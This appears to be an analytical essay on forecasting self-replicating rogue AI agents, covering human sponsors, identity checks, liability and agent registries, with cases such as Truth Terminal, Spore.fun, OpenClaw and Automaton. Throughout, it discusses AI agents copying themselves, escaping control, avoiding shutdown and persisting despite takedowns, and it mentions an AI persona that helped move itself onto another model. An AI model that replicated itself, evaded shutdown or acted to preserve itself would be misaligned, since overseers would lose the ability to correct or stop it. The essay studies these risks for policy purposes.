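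Metaculus collects probability estimates from volunteers. Its question *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* has a deadline of 2030 and had no estimates yet in January 2025. *AI Warning Signs* is a copy of the question on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Under its rules, an AI system must copy itself to at least 50 devices, and at least one copy must then copy itself. If there are exactly 50 devices, at least ten must belong to somebody other than the main owner. The replication "must not rely on continued human control". An accident and an "intentional release" both count, but a system that needs a deliberate signal from its operator to keep replicating does not.

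Launch-and-detach clearly qualifies under these rules. The case is less clear if Daniel pays the hosting bill every month but gives no orders. The rules emphasize control, which suggests that his agents would count, but somebody could argue that each payment is a deliberate signal to continue.

If payments are allowed, a sponsor could meet the threshold cheaply by renting fifty servers at $2 an hour each, or $100 an hour in total. Renting them from two companies would satisfy the rule on owners. The word "virus" in the question's title suggests that it was meant to cover break-ins, but the rules don't require any. Stricter identity checks should change this forecast very little, because a sponsor passes them and an agent that spreads by breaking into machines never faces them.

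Other questions do require break-ins. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, with the AI on each one taking over the next "against the will of the entity which owns" it. A server rented with Daniel's card would not count, however many copies ran on it, because the hosting company agreed to the rental. *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* has a similar rule, and counts both a maliciously designed virus containing a neural network and an AI that escapes to get more computing power or avoid being turned off. The "user" in the title is whoever uses the hardware that receives the copy. So a human may help the agent at the start, as long as nobody on the receiving end agreed to the copy.

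Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs* required only that the replicating models be involved "in some important way" before 2025, so a criminal gang's agents would have qualified.

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* is stricter about human intentions. It excludes an AI that somebody trained to cause harm, or that a student deliberately trained to break out of test environments, because its writer wanted cases in which the harmful goals appear spontaneously. But the incident need not involve copying. One example is a computer assistant that installs software to switch itself back on. The market's high price is therefore no evidence that replication is likely.

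The checks could matter most for Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), which concerns a capability. If "capable" means the model must be able to do everything itself, including opening the accounts, identity checks could delay the date by years. If a person may supply the accounts, the checks wouldn't delay it. The title fits either reading. In February 2025, Metaculus showed a median date of November 2026, with half of the probability between December 2025 and October 2027, based on only two forecasters.

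| Question | Last known value | Would stricter identity checks change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Warning Signs* (50 devices before 2030) | 82 per cent, April 2025, 18 traders | Very little |
| Metaculus, date of the first capable model | 13 May 2026, as of November 2025, 3 forecasters | Possibly a lot, depending on the meaning of "capable" |
| Metaculus, major cyberattack before 2025 | 0.5 per cent, December 2024, 41 forecasters | Very little |
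| Manifold, spread through malware before 2025 | Resolved No, January 2025 | No, since rented servers don't count |
| Manifold, rogue AI incident by 2029 | 89 per cent, July 2025, 44 traders | No, since copying isn't needed |

None of these numbers deserves much weight. Two have expired, the rest are more than ten months old, and a date based on three people's guesses could move by a year if a fourth person added theirs. The forecast date of 13 May 2026 has also passed, without general agreement that such a model arrived then.

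Informal forecasters run into the same problem. In an online discussion in summer 2026, one participant predicted that by the end of the year there would be a self-replicating agent on the internet that nobody could eradicate, and that it would barely affect most people's lives. Another gave a 30 per cent chance that this had already happened on a small scale. Someone then asked whether agent programs that people install by hand should count, and why it mattered that no human was involved. The first participant said they should not count, because people were worried about autonomous replication, but agreed that humans spreading agents would also be hard to stop.

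Two questions would separate the two routes. The first would count any lasting population of rogue agents, with or without human help. The second would count only a population that nobody had knowingly given accounts, money, hardware or legal identity in, say, the past six months. If forecasters gave 37 per cent to the first and 10 per cent to the second, the formula would imply a 30 per cent chance of the sponsored route, assuming the two routes are independent. The second question would be hard to settle, because a population with a hidden sponsor would look the same as one without a sponsor.

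### Which premise is weakest

The first premise is well supported, with one qualification. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that open models have already completed replication experiments in the laboratory. But it is much easier for a model to copy itself onto a prepared machine than to keep running for a year while companies close its accounts. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that autonomous replication needs a model able to do tasks that take weeks. At the time, GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, and open models tend to follow the leading closed ones after a delay.

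A sponsor can make up for a weak model by repairing the servers himself, but if he has to do that every day, he is the one doing the replicating. So some of the delay that people attribute to identity checks may come from the model's weakness, and using a sponsor's passport to pass the checks would not remove that part of the delay.

The second premise looks almost certain when phrased as "somebody, somewhere, would do it". Suppose 100,000 people hold the weights and one in 10,000 would launch a rogue agent. That makes ten willing people on average, and the chance that there are none is about one in 22,000.

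Launching an agent is easier than sustaining it, however. If only one holder in a million would keep paying for a rogue agent for a year, despite the cost and possible legal trouble, the chance of finding even one falls to about 10 per cent. These proportions are invented, and the record of people who have actually tried is better evidence, but they show how much the chance of finding a willing sponsor depends on what the sponsor has to do. In Ånestrand's scenario, many countries eventually make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, which would mainly discourage sponsors who have to keep paying.

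The third premise is strong for the first few accounts, because Daniel is an ordinary customer, but it weakens as he opens more. Every account he opens with true details has his name on it, and providers can use that name after he has passed the check.

The fourth premise is the weakest because "one success" can mean either passing a check or founding a population that lasts, and the first does not guarantee the second. Segerie makes the best case for the premise, arguing that even if the authorities somehow restarted every machine at every large cloud company, individuals could download the model and launch it again, or the agent could lie dormant on someone's own computer. It would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

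Another critic replied to Segerie that replicating agents would operate at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find and shut them down. Once they were spending serious money, they would also have to fool law enforcement. Segerie answered that an agent released only to copy itself as much as possible would not have to compete with anyone, provided that it could pay its own way. He was right that such an agent could have very modest needs, but the price argument casts doubt on whether it could cover even those.

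In the birth-and-death model, a single copy has about a 9 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage if copies replicate 10 per cent faster than they are taken down. A sponsor who can make ten attempts has a 61 per cent chance that at least one lineage lasts. If the hosting companies recognise him and refuse him after the third attempt, his chance falls to 25 per cent. An identity check that he passed every time would then have cut his chance of success by more than half, because it let the companies connect his attempts. This works only if the companies share information or reach the same conclusion separately, and they often do neither.

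The model also assumes that the copies can pay for their own growth. If they can't, the population is limited by the sponsor's budget. At $1,440 a month for each copy, one determined person with a good salary could keep an agent running for a year, which would be enough to settle a forecast about whether any rogue agent survives that long. The 100,000 copies in Ånestrand's scenario would cost $144 million a month, so nearly all of that money would have to come from the agents' own earnings. That many copies could not all run under the names of the people who launched the first ones, so an agent that had outgrown its sponsor would face the checks much as an unsponsored agent does.

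## What can the checks still do after a person has passed them?

Companies can use the records they keep under a sponsor's name to limit how many copies of an agent he supports and to close all his accounts together. The records also help investigators find him after the agent does harm. Some people will refuse to sponsor an agent because they expect to be held responsible for it.

### How many copies one person can support

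If agents run only on accounts that sponsors have opened, then:

copies = sponsors × accounts per sponsor × copies per account

Hosting companies usually cap what a new customer can rent, and the number of companies is limited. If Daniel has five accounts and can run two copies on each, he can support ten copies. At that rate, running 10,000 copies would take 1,000 people like him, and running the 100,000 copies in Ånestrand's scenario would take 10,000. The previous section's invented figures gave only ten people willing to launch an agent, who could support 100 copies in total.

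Most private sponsors would run out of money before they ran out of accounts. The account limits matter more once the agents earn enough to cover their own costs, because then the agents are limited only by how many people are willing to open accounts for them.

However, a well-funded company has far higher limits. A hosting company will rent hundreds of chips to a business that signs a contract and pays its bills. The table uses invented account sizes and the earlier cost of $1,440 a month per copy.

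| Sponsor | Accounts | Copies per account | Total copies | Monthly cost | Sponsors needed for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | 5 | 2 | 10 | $14,400 | 1,000 |
| Wealthy person | 5 | 10 | 50 | $72,000 | 200 |
| Funded company | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | $1.44 million | 10 |

The objection is right about the number of people, since ten companies are much easier to find than 1,000 volunteers, and a single rich sponsor could own all ten. But a business renting 500 chips has to deal with a sales team, go through a credit check and probably answer questions about what it is building. It also spends enough that somebody will notice if the spending stops making sense. The limit on scale therefore works well against hobbyists, but it is a poor defense against anyone who has a million dollars a month to spend.

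The number of copies per account is not fixed either. One running model can answer requests from many agents at once, just as a commercial provider serves many customers from the same machines. Daniel's ten chips could support hundreds of agents if each worked slowly. But they would all stop when the hosting company closed the few accounts they shared.

### From a harmful act back to the sponsor

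Suppose Daniel's agent emails a false invoice to a small business, which pays it. Investigators can trace both the email and the payment. The email may record the internet address of the server that sent it, and the hosting company can look up who was renting that address at the time. Its billing file contains a phone number and a card, and the bank that issued the card has a record of whose identity it verified. If the payment went to a bank account, the bank that received it also has a record of the account holder.

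Police usually need a legal order for each company. Requests to another country can take months, and a hosting company may have deleted its logs by then. If the logs survive and Daniel opened his accounts honestly, both trails lead to him. A stolen passport would have led police to its owner instead. Tracing therefore works best against sponsors who sign up honestly, and the sign-up checks do not stop them.

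Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that produces offspring and changes its strategies over a long period may end up behaving very differently from its original design. It then becomes difficult to trace a harmful act to a particular human in a way that a court would accept. This matters most when investigators have only the agent's behaviour to go on, because a billing record identifies the same customer however much the software has changed.

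The billing trail ends when a copy earns its own cryptocurrency and uses it to rent a server from a company that does not ask for a name. Public blockchains may still show where the first money in the copy's wallet came from. If Daniel bought those coins through a verified exchange account, the exchange can identify him, but the transfer proves only that he once sent money to that wallet. A prosecutor would still have to show what he knew about the copy that did the harm.

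### Losing every account at once

In symbols, with λ for a rate, an agent wins the race that Qu and colleagues describe between new copies and takedowns when:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The condition is reasonable if copies are shut down one at a time for unrelated reasons. But copies under one sponsor's name share his card, phone number and bank, so they can all be shut down on the same day.

Suppose each copy starts new ones at a rate of 0.5 a month, and hosting companies shut down individual copies at a rate of 0.2 a month for sending spam or missing a payment. There is also a one in six chance each month that somebody connects Daniel's accounts and closes them all. Each copy then faces a total takedown rate of about 0.37 a month, well below 0.5, so the persistence condition holds.

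Yet the chance that all of Daniel's accounts escape closure for a year is (5/6)¹², or about 11 per cent. Faster copying does not improve that chance, because the new copies use the same accounts. With ten unconnected sponsors, the chance that at least one escapes closure for the year would be about 70 per cent. If they all paid their bills from one shared bank account, that chance would fall back to about 11 per cent.

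What the checks can still do also depends on how the developer makes money from the agent. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which an agent's copies share one wallet with the developer, keep separate wallets but pay him a share of their surplus, or keep everything they earn. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because those give him a reason to build the agent. A shared wallet also lets him cut off the copies' funds, so a court that can compel him can stop them.

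A hosting company that bans Daniel has no general duty to warn its competitors, and privacy law may limit what it can tell them. A bank can do more, since freezing one account can stop the payments to five hosting companies. Daniel could also restart the agent later with a friend's card. Knowing his name would then be of little use to the companies, but the friend would have to accept the same risk.

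### What a sponsor risks in court

If Daniel told his agent to commit fraud, using AI would not excuse him. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law for practising lawyers, explains that someone who uses AI to commit a crime is judged by his own acts and intentions, as with any other tool. Daniel gives no orders, so his position is much less clear.

Suppose the agent begins taking deposits for website repairs that it never does. Fraud requires intent, and Daniel had none when he launched it. Prosecutors might argue that he aided the fraud by supplying the accounts, but aiding and abetting typically requires doing something to further the crime with the aim of making it succeed. An accomplice also has to help somebody else commit an offence, and software cannot be guilty of one. A separate part of the federal statute covers anyone who wilfully causes an act that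 would be a crime if he did it himself, but that also depends on what Daniel intended.

The guide compares two prosecutions that give some idea of where Daniel would stand. The managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, went to prison or faced trial over prostitution adverts that their staff had edited to avoid detection. FedEx faced charges for carrying illegal pharmacies' parcels after officials had repeatedly warned it, but the government dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had served the pharmacies like any other customer. Daniel provides tailored support to a single agent, which makes him look worse than FedEx, but he has done nothing specifically to help it cheat people.

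Each complaint a sponsor ignores makes his legal position worse. In *People v. Knoller*, a California woman kept walking two powerful dogs without muzzles despite warnings and about thirty incidents, until they killed a neighbour. The state's Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder without intending to kill if she knew that her conduct endangered someone's life. A sponsor who kept paying for an agent after learning that it was interfering with hospital equipment might face similar liability. Most of what an agent would do for money endangers nobody's life, so this reasoning covers only the gravest cases.

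For ordinary fraud, Daniel should probably worry more about his bank account, where the deposits arrive. Once he knows where they came from, using them to rent more servers may be money laundering. Deliberately avoiding the facts might not protect him, because courts can treat that as knowledge.

In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He was speaking about cryptocurrency but described the law as technology neutral. His statement would reassure someone who publishes model weights more than someone who launches an agent and pays its bills.

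A victim who sues for damages does not have to prove a crime. Courts attribute what software does to the people or companies behind it. When Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistake, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that the unpredictability of agents is a poor defence to a negligence claim. A person can be liable for negligence if they could foresee the kind of harm, even if nobody could foresee exactly how it would happen. Published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make this kind of harm easy to foresee.

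They write mainly about companies and public bodies, but much the same argument would apply to a private person who launches an agent. It is still an open question whether the person who deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if he took reasonable care.

Damages deter people who have something to lose. Someone with savings and a house might hesitate to lend an agent his accounts for a share of its earnings, but a student with debts has much less to fear from a lawsuit. Qu and colleagues expect legal risk to have little effect on people who act from curiosity, ideology or malice, particularly when launching an agent costs little. Dean Ball writes in his Hyperdimensional essay that several people, some of them quite well-resourced, have told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Their openness suggests that they don't much fear the law, which appears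 to contain no offence aimed at what they describe.

### Identifiers for agents

Ball would give every agent a permanent identifier, much like a Social Security number. In many transactions, the agent would have to show everyone involved which human it belonged to. The humans would need unique identifiers too, so that agents could be linked to them.

Ball would put agents with no responsible human in a separate class. They could trade if they obeyed the law, but any that committed crimes would be blacklisted and lose access to their assets. Some activities, such as buying land or operating machinery, would be off limits unless a responsible human backed them. Ball opposes a complete ban because it would leave such agents only illegal work, and he compares the likely result to the War on Drugs.

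Daniel could comply with this system quite easily, since he is happy to have the agent connected to him. A business the agent cheated could then identify him immediately, without waiting for a hosting company's logs. If he wanted to hide the connection, he could leave the agent undeclared and let it use his card as if he were typing.

One version of the plan might even make sponsors more valuable. Ball considers attaching identifiers to a whole model or model family, so that serious crimes by some agents, though many more than one, would blacklist every self-sovereign agent running on the same model. He thinks this would give AI agents that do research for AI companies a reason to align their successors well. But the blacklist wouldn't cover agents with human owners, so self-sovereign agents would have a strong reason to find one. It may also be hard to say which family an open-weight model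 belongs to once someone has modified it enough.

### "Know your agent"

A "know your agent" check would do for software some of what KYC does for customers, by establishing which agent a business was dealing with, whom the agent acted for and what that person had authorised. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* describes an International Monetary Fund paper that supports such checks on the grounds that customer checks and multi-factor authentication rely on a human doing something explicit, such as approving a payment, and an agent that pays on its own removes that step.

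Britain has taken some steps towards such checks. In June 2026 the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, said that accountability "must remain clear" where firms use agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In July the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), an independent report that the Treasury welcomed, found that existing law left unclear who was responsible when a payment involved several agents and companies. The law firm Linklaters (2026) lists among its recommendations a public-private framework covering legal liability, "Know Your Agent" protocols and ways for machines to authenticate one another.

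Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October the FCA said it would work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, guidance issued on 24 November says financial firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do and what its user has consented to, and should consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* explains that the FCA can fine or prosecute firms that break its existing rules, and ban individuals from regulated work. This pressure falls on firms, which are much easier to punish than an agent because they have offices and managers.

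These plans are mostly designed for a shopper whose assistant buys the wrong thing, or a fraudster impersonating a shopper. Daniel would pass such a check by answering truthfully, just as he would truthfully sign a payment mandate, though his answer could be evidence against him if a victim later sued.

The check would matter more if the authority expired. Suppose Daniel had to renew it in person every three months. His agent could continue as long as he kept renewing, but an agent whose owner had abandoned it would lose access to banks and shops within three months. Some payment mandates already have an expiry date, though the user can choose it. Mandatory renewal would inconvenience ordinary users, and an assistant could stop paying the electricity bill because its user forgot to renew.

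A rule against accepting money from agent-controlled wallets would also affect the agent that has left its sponsor, but it would have little effect on one that pays with Daniel's card.

### Registered copies, bonds and liability for enablers

Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which every agent that does anything of consequence is linked to an identified person or company. The register would also record who created the agent and what authority that person gave it. An agent asking for computing power, payment or data would present a credential that the other side could check against the register. If an agent copied itself outside the system, the copy would have no valid credential, and participating businesses would refuse it.

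This would make the formula for scale harder to avoid, because the register would show how many copies Daniel was responsible for, whichever companies hosted them. An agent that broke into computers could still use them without anyone's approval. Blycha and colleagues accept this limit and leave the problem to network security. They cite a simplified Anthropic test in which an open model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, after the testers had made breaking in trivially easy.

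The scheme's value would also depend on how many businesses joined. If 60 per cent of hosting companies refused unregistered copies, an agent could rent from the other 40 per cent, perhaps at a higher price. Blycha and colleagues therefore want agents registered from the start of deployment. Every unregistered agent that replicates adds to the number outside the register, and an agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.

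The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed three levels of registration modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. The standard level would record its function, its permissions and a responsible deployer, in return for some legal protection. Full registration would add a bond, which is money or a guarantee available to pay for harm.

A bond would affect even sponsors who don't fear lawsuits, because they would have to post it before the agent did anything. If each copy needed a $5,000 deposit, Daniel's ten copies would tie up $50,000, and 10,000 copies would tie up $50 million. The rule would also need a penalty for failing to register an agent. Lawmakers could make the person who starts an unregistered agent strictly liable for everything it and its descendants do. Victims would then not have to prove which copy harmed them or what the sponsor knew,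 but they would still have to find him, and he would need money to pay them.

Qu and colleagues consider giving a self-sovereign agent a limited legal personality, so that a court could sue it, fine it or require it to carry insurance. They warn that people might hide behind it, as they sometimes hide behind companies. They prefer to let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping residual liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from its deployment, especially anyone who left out required safeguards.

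This proposal fits the sponsor more directly than the others, since paying an agent's hosting bill plainly enables it. It would need careful limits, because hosting companies, publishers of open weights and freelancers who worked for the agent also enable it in some sense, and most of them don't know it. Requiring knowledge would protect them, but it would also let Daniel claim ignorance until the first complaint arrived. The rule might therefore have to treat launching an agent without any means of stopping it as sufficient fault.

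A harsh rule could also discourage sponsors from helping to stop an agent after its launch. If Daniel expected to be ruined whatever he did, he might abandon the agent and delete his records instead of telling the hosting company where the copies were. A reduced penalty for sponsors who report an agent and help stop it would give him a reason to come forward.

### Privacy and enforcement

A system that links every agent to a person could easily become one that links everything a person does online to their name. Ball takes this risk seriously because he values anonymous speech, so he would require identification only where the stakes justify it, such as for renting large amounts of computing power or ordering synthetic DNA. In other cases, a site could learn that a real human had opened an account without learning who. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the register should be "name-blind",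 hold no contents of contracts or conversations, and have an independent registrar who owes duties to a court or regulator.

These replies deal with what shops and websites can see. To trace Daniel after a fraud, however, somebody must be able to link the register to his name, and a government or a hacker could misuse that link. The protection would depend on who could open the record and on what grounds. Ball doubts that Americans would trust a federal scheme, and suspects that a company or non-profit may have to build the register with government help. But people who distrust the government may not trust a technology company either.

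The enforcement objection is that people who mean harm will not register their agents, and leaving an agent undeclared is still the simplest way to evade the checks. Biometric Update's *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* reports a related warning from the British banking industry's trade body that verification systems could become valuable targets for fraud.

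Businesses can still look for agents that do not declare themselves, though this is only a partial solution. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says that some payment platforms admit only registered agents, while other models analyse an agent's behaviour to work out its purpose. An account that does careful work at every hour of the week is probably not run by a person. But as more people let assistants shop and work for them, this will become normal, and it will be harder to tell a neglected agent from a supervised one.

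Another difficulty is that Daniel's agent could rent servers in a country with no register. Qu and colleagues accept that controls by cloud companies and governments would raise the barriers, but argue that they affect "prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries. This is a good argument that controls cannot prevent every rogue agent, but a weaker reason to give them up, because ten copies on one man's credit card are a much smaller problem than 10,000.

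## Who would sponsor such an agent, and who has tried?

Few people would pay $1,440 a month for each copy of an agent that takes no orders from them, so Daniel's reasons matter to a forecaster. He might want a profit, or an experiment or artwork to show people. He might believe on principle that AI agents should run free, want to do damage, or have grown fond of the character the agent plays. His motive affects how long he would keep paying and whether he would mind losing the power to stop the agent.

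### Profit is usually a reason to keep control

Qu and colleagues argue that developers have a financial reason to build a fully self-sovereign agent, even though an agent they can't control may stop serving their profits. They see platforms as the greater threat to those profits, because a marketplace can suspend the agent's account, a model provider can slow its requests, and either can change its rules. An agent that depends on no single platform loses less when this happens, so they expect it to earn more in the long run.

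This is a good argument for running an agent on several platforms, but a much weaker one for giving up control of it, since an owner can do the first without the second. Suppose Daniel's agent makes $500 a month after costs and works on one platform, which has a 20 per cent chance each month of shutting it out for good. On average, it lasts five months and makes $2,500. If working on several platforms cuts the monthly risk to 10 per cent, it lasts ten months on average and makes $5,000. Daniel gets all of that if he holds the wallet. If he lets the agent hold the wallet and send him 30 per cent, he gets $1,500, which is less than the $2,500 he would have kept from the single-platform agent.

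An owner has more financial reason to give up control of an agent when his control puts the money at risk, for instance because a court could order him to hand it over. A fraudster might then prefer to let each copy keep its own wallet and pay him a share of its surplus, because this puts some distance between him and the agent. But the payments could still be traced to him, and an agent that rewrites its own strategies might stop sending them.

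People can also profit from an agent's fame without controlling it. A meme coin is a cryptocurrency with no real use, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. Someone who holds coins linked to an agent gains when the agent becomes famous, even if its work earns nothing. Saying that nobody controls the agent is good advertising. Much of the money in the best-known cases came from meme coins.

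### Motives that survive the loss of control

| Motive | What the sponsor wants | Does he need control? | How long would he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's earnings | A share of the surplus | Yes | While it makes money |
| A linked coin | A higher price | No | While people trade the coin |
| Experiment or art | Something to watch or exhibit | No | Until he loses interest |
| Ideology | To prove a point | No | Possibly for years |
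| Malice | Stolen money, or damage | For theft, mostly yes | While it serves him |
| Attachment | The character's survival | Not necessarily | Possibly for years |

Dean Ball writes in his Hyperdimensional essay that people have told him they plan to release agents. Some regard it as a kind of performance art, and others are fanatically committed to the idea that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe. Ball thinks the law may one day treat such releases as crimes.

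He gives no names or numbers, and people who announce a plan like this at a party may not carry it out. But neither group needs the agents to make money, and the wealthier people among them could pay for a long time. At the price given earlier, $1 million would run 57 copies for a year even if they earned nothing.

At least one group has announced such a plan. Moloch Research launched an agent called NAVIR in November 2024 as an art project about an AI that hoards computing power. It later said that it was building a version nobody could stop, and that deciding what counts as harmful was not its concern. Such announcements are partly marketing. In 2025 the group described a system it was still refining, which suggests that the agent still needed its makers.

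Qu and colleagues compare people who might release agents as open-ended experiments to the founders of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free operating system. Only the first comparison is close, because Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator disappeared around 2011 and the system carried on, whereas Tim Berners-Lee and Richard Stallman stayed with the web and GNU for decades. Bitcoin kept running because it pays the people who run its computers. A released agent would also have to pay for its computing, or find people willing to run it for free.

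A malicious sponsor who wants stolen money has the same reason to keep control of the agent as any other owner, while one who only wants to cause damage can start it and leave. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses Emotet, a family of malicious software, as an example of how persistent criminals can be. In 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had people who could rebuild it, and so would a rogue agent with a criminal sponsor.

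Attachment is the least familiar motive, but it may be the most durable. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and soon restored it for paying customers after many users complained. Some had come to treat the model as a friend. In the persona experiment of April 2026, a GPT-4o character helped to move itself onto an open-weight model, so a devoted user might no longer need the original company. Such a user would probably think of the monthly bill as keeping a friend from disappearing, not as sponsoring a rogue agent. They would have little reason to let the character copy itself, though, so this motive might produce long-lived agents but not many of them.

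### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on X in June 2024, was the first famous case. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, built it by fine-tuning an open-weight Llama model and provided its account and computing power. The bot posted jokes, obscenities and requests for money. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

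In October 2024 somebody else created a meme coin based on a running joke in the bot's posts and gave the bot some of the coins. The bot promoted the coin. The coin's total market value briefly passed $1 billion, and the bot's holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper. By the end of 2025 the coin had lost most of its value.

Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as an autonomous chatbot that manages a social media account and a wallet, and count it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. It is only partial because Ayrey stayed involved, vetting posts and looking after the money. Its income came from a donor and speculators rather than from customers buying its work, and it did not copy itself. The BBC was still covering the bot in October 2025, with a headline about its fight to become a person. Forecasters can learn from this case that a chatbot with no money of its own can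 attract a great deal of it if the bot is funny and its owner is well connected.

Spore.fun, which began in late 2024, went further by designing its agents to reproduce. Each agent issued its own meme coin, paid for its server with the proceeds of early trading, and posted on social media to attract buyers. Once the coin's total value reached a set threshold, the agent produced offspring. Agents that failed were supposed to shut themselves down. Under the rules, only an AI could create another AI.

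Agents did issue coins, pay for computing and reproduce, at least for a while. But people had written the reproduction rule, built the platform and arranged the supply of servers, so an agent only had to reach the threshold. This was much easier than finding a hosting company that would accept it as a customer.

Anyone who bought an agent's coin on Spore.fun was also sponsoring the agent, because the purchase helped pay for its server. Most buyers were probably just gambling on the price, but those who understood the scheme were knowingly giving the agent money. A thousand people spending $20 each could support an agent that none of them would have supported alone, and none of them would have to verify their identity on its behalf.

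This kind of support disappears quickly when people lose interest in the coin. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues judged that systems such as Truth Terminal and Spore.fun remained economically limited, because most relied on one source of income, typically issuing meme coins, that a platform could disrupt by changing its policies. No published record shows a Spore.fun lineage supporting itself by other work.

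### Agents built on OpenClaw

OpenClaw brought this sort of experiment to ordinary users in late January 2026. Owners installed the software on their own computers and gave it access to whatever it needed. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, some gave their agents credit card numbers or left a browser logged into a payment service. These owners supplied much of what identity checks would otherwise deny an agent.

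Many of these agents soon joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *Into the mist*, an early February issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark compared it to the Wright brothers' first flights because it had tens of thousands of agents, while earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds. It is hard to know how much of the conversation the agents produced on their own, because people faked some posts and heavily prompted others. By mid-March Moltbook had lost nearly all its momentum, although OpenClaw was still growing fast.

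Owners also tried to make their agents pay for themselves. They set the agents to work on prediction markets, small freelance jobs and new coins, and some agents applied for jobs. One popular product was a guide to making money with OpenClaw. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of the attempts to earn money failed and some succeeded, but that it is very difficult to separate the successes from hype.

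Other early reports of earnings have a similar problem. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post by a man whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. That would be a respectable return if the agent cost little to run, but the $200 is revenue before costs. A site that pays for clicks also may not keep paying for 2,000 machine-written articles a week.

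Most OpenClaw agents were never rogue, because they normally have an owner who can turn them off. But they show how readily people give software access to their accounts, even software they don't understand well. An owner who stopped monitoring his agent could become its sponsor without ever deciding to, if he could no longer control it and knew it was still running on his money.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, thought the decisive change would come when open-weight models could support agents like these. He wrote that companies would then be unable to control the agents through their own platforms, and that the agents would spread according to how much computing power was available. Model providers would lose that control, but hosting companies and banks would still have records of whoever was paying.

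### Automaton and Conway

On 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen, a young American entrepreneur, announced on X that he had built "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as CryptoRank reported. He called the program Automaton, and his organisation, Conway, offered a hosting service for it. Wen thinks AI models are already intelligent enough to act for themselves but are held back by needing a human to log in, lend credentials or approve payments, and he set out to remove that need.

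Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's description of its own software, describes a program that creates a cryptocurrency wallet when a person first runs it and asks for a name, an address for the creator and a "genesis prompt", the instruction that gives the agent its purpose. The agent then works in a loop much like the one in the METR tests, but it also monitors its balance. As the money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

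A successful automaton is supposed to replicate by setting up a new virtual machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing a genesis prompt for the child. It can also edit its own code. Three rules govern both, the first of which forbids harming people and takes priority over survival. The agent can't change the rules, but the code is open source, so a person could remove them before starting an agent.

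Wen's claim that no human is needed comes from the company itself, and several details in the company's description seem to conflict with it. A person installs the program and writes its first instruction. The creator has a command for sending it money and full rights to audit every change it makes. When the service needed more capacity, Wen bought the servers.

Conway also offered agents several leading closed models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The companies that sell those models require an account, so some person or company, probably Conway, had to hold one for the agents. Conway may well have let an agent rent a server without identifying anybody. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, described Conway's ability to do this at any meaningful scale as "yet to be verified". Even if Conway could, it would replace thousands of small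 sponsors with one large one. If its suppliers cut it off, the parent and child agents on its servers could all stop together.

In an interview two days after the launch, Wen said that thousands of automatons were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes each time he added it, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. He was vague about which of them were making money, saying that an agent with a profitable strategy would not advertise it.

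He may be right about that, but someone whose customers pay their own bills doesn't usually max out his credit cards. The thousands of automatons were also copies of the program that kept checking the project's code page for updates, and those checks don't show who started them. BestHub's *Automaton* lists only four commands for starting one, so curious people could easily have started them all without any agent reproducing.

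Wen may also have earned money from a cryptocurrency. An article on the site of the exchange MEXC describes a coin advertised as passing part of its transaction fees to him, and reports that his indirect interactions with it added to market excitement. If he did receive the fees, he could have profited from the publicity while the agents lost money, much as coin holders profited from the publicity around Truth Terminal.

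### Buterin's objection

The project's best-known critic was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the network that automatons use for their wallets. He replied to Wen on 19 February. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes him: "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing". By feedback distance he meant roughly how long an AI acts before people can judge the results and correct it.

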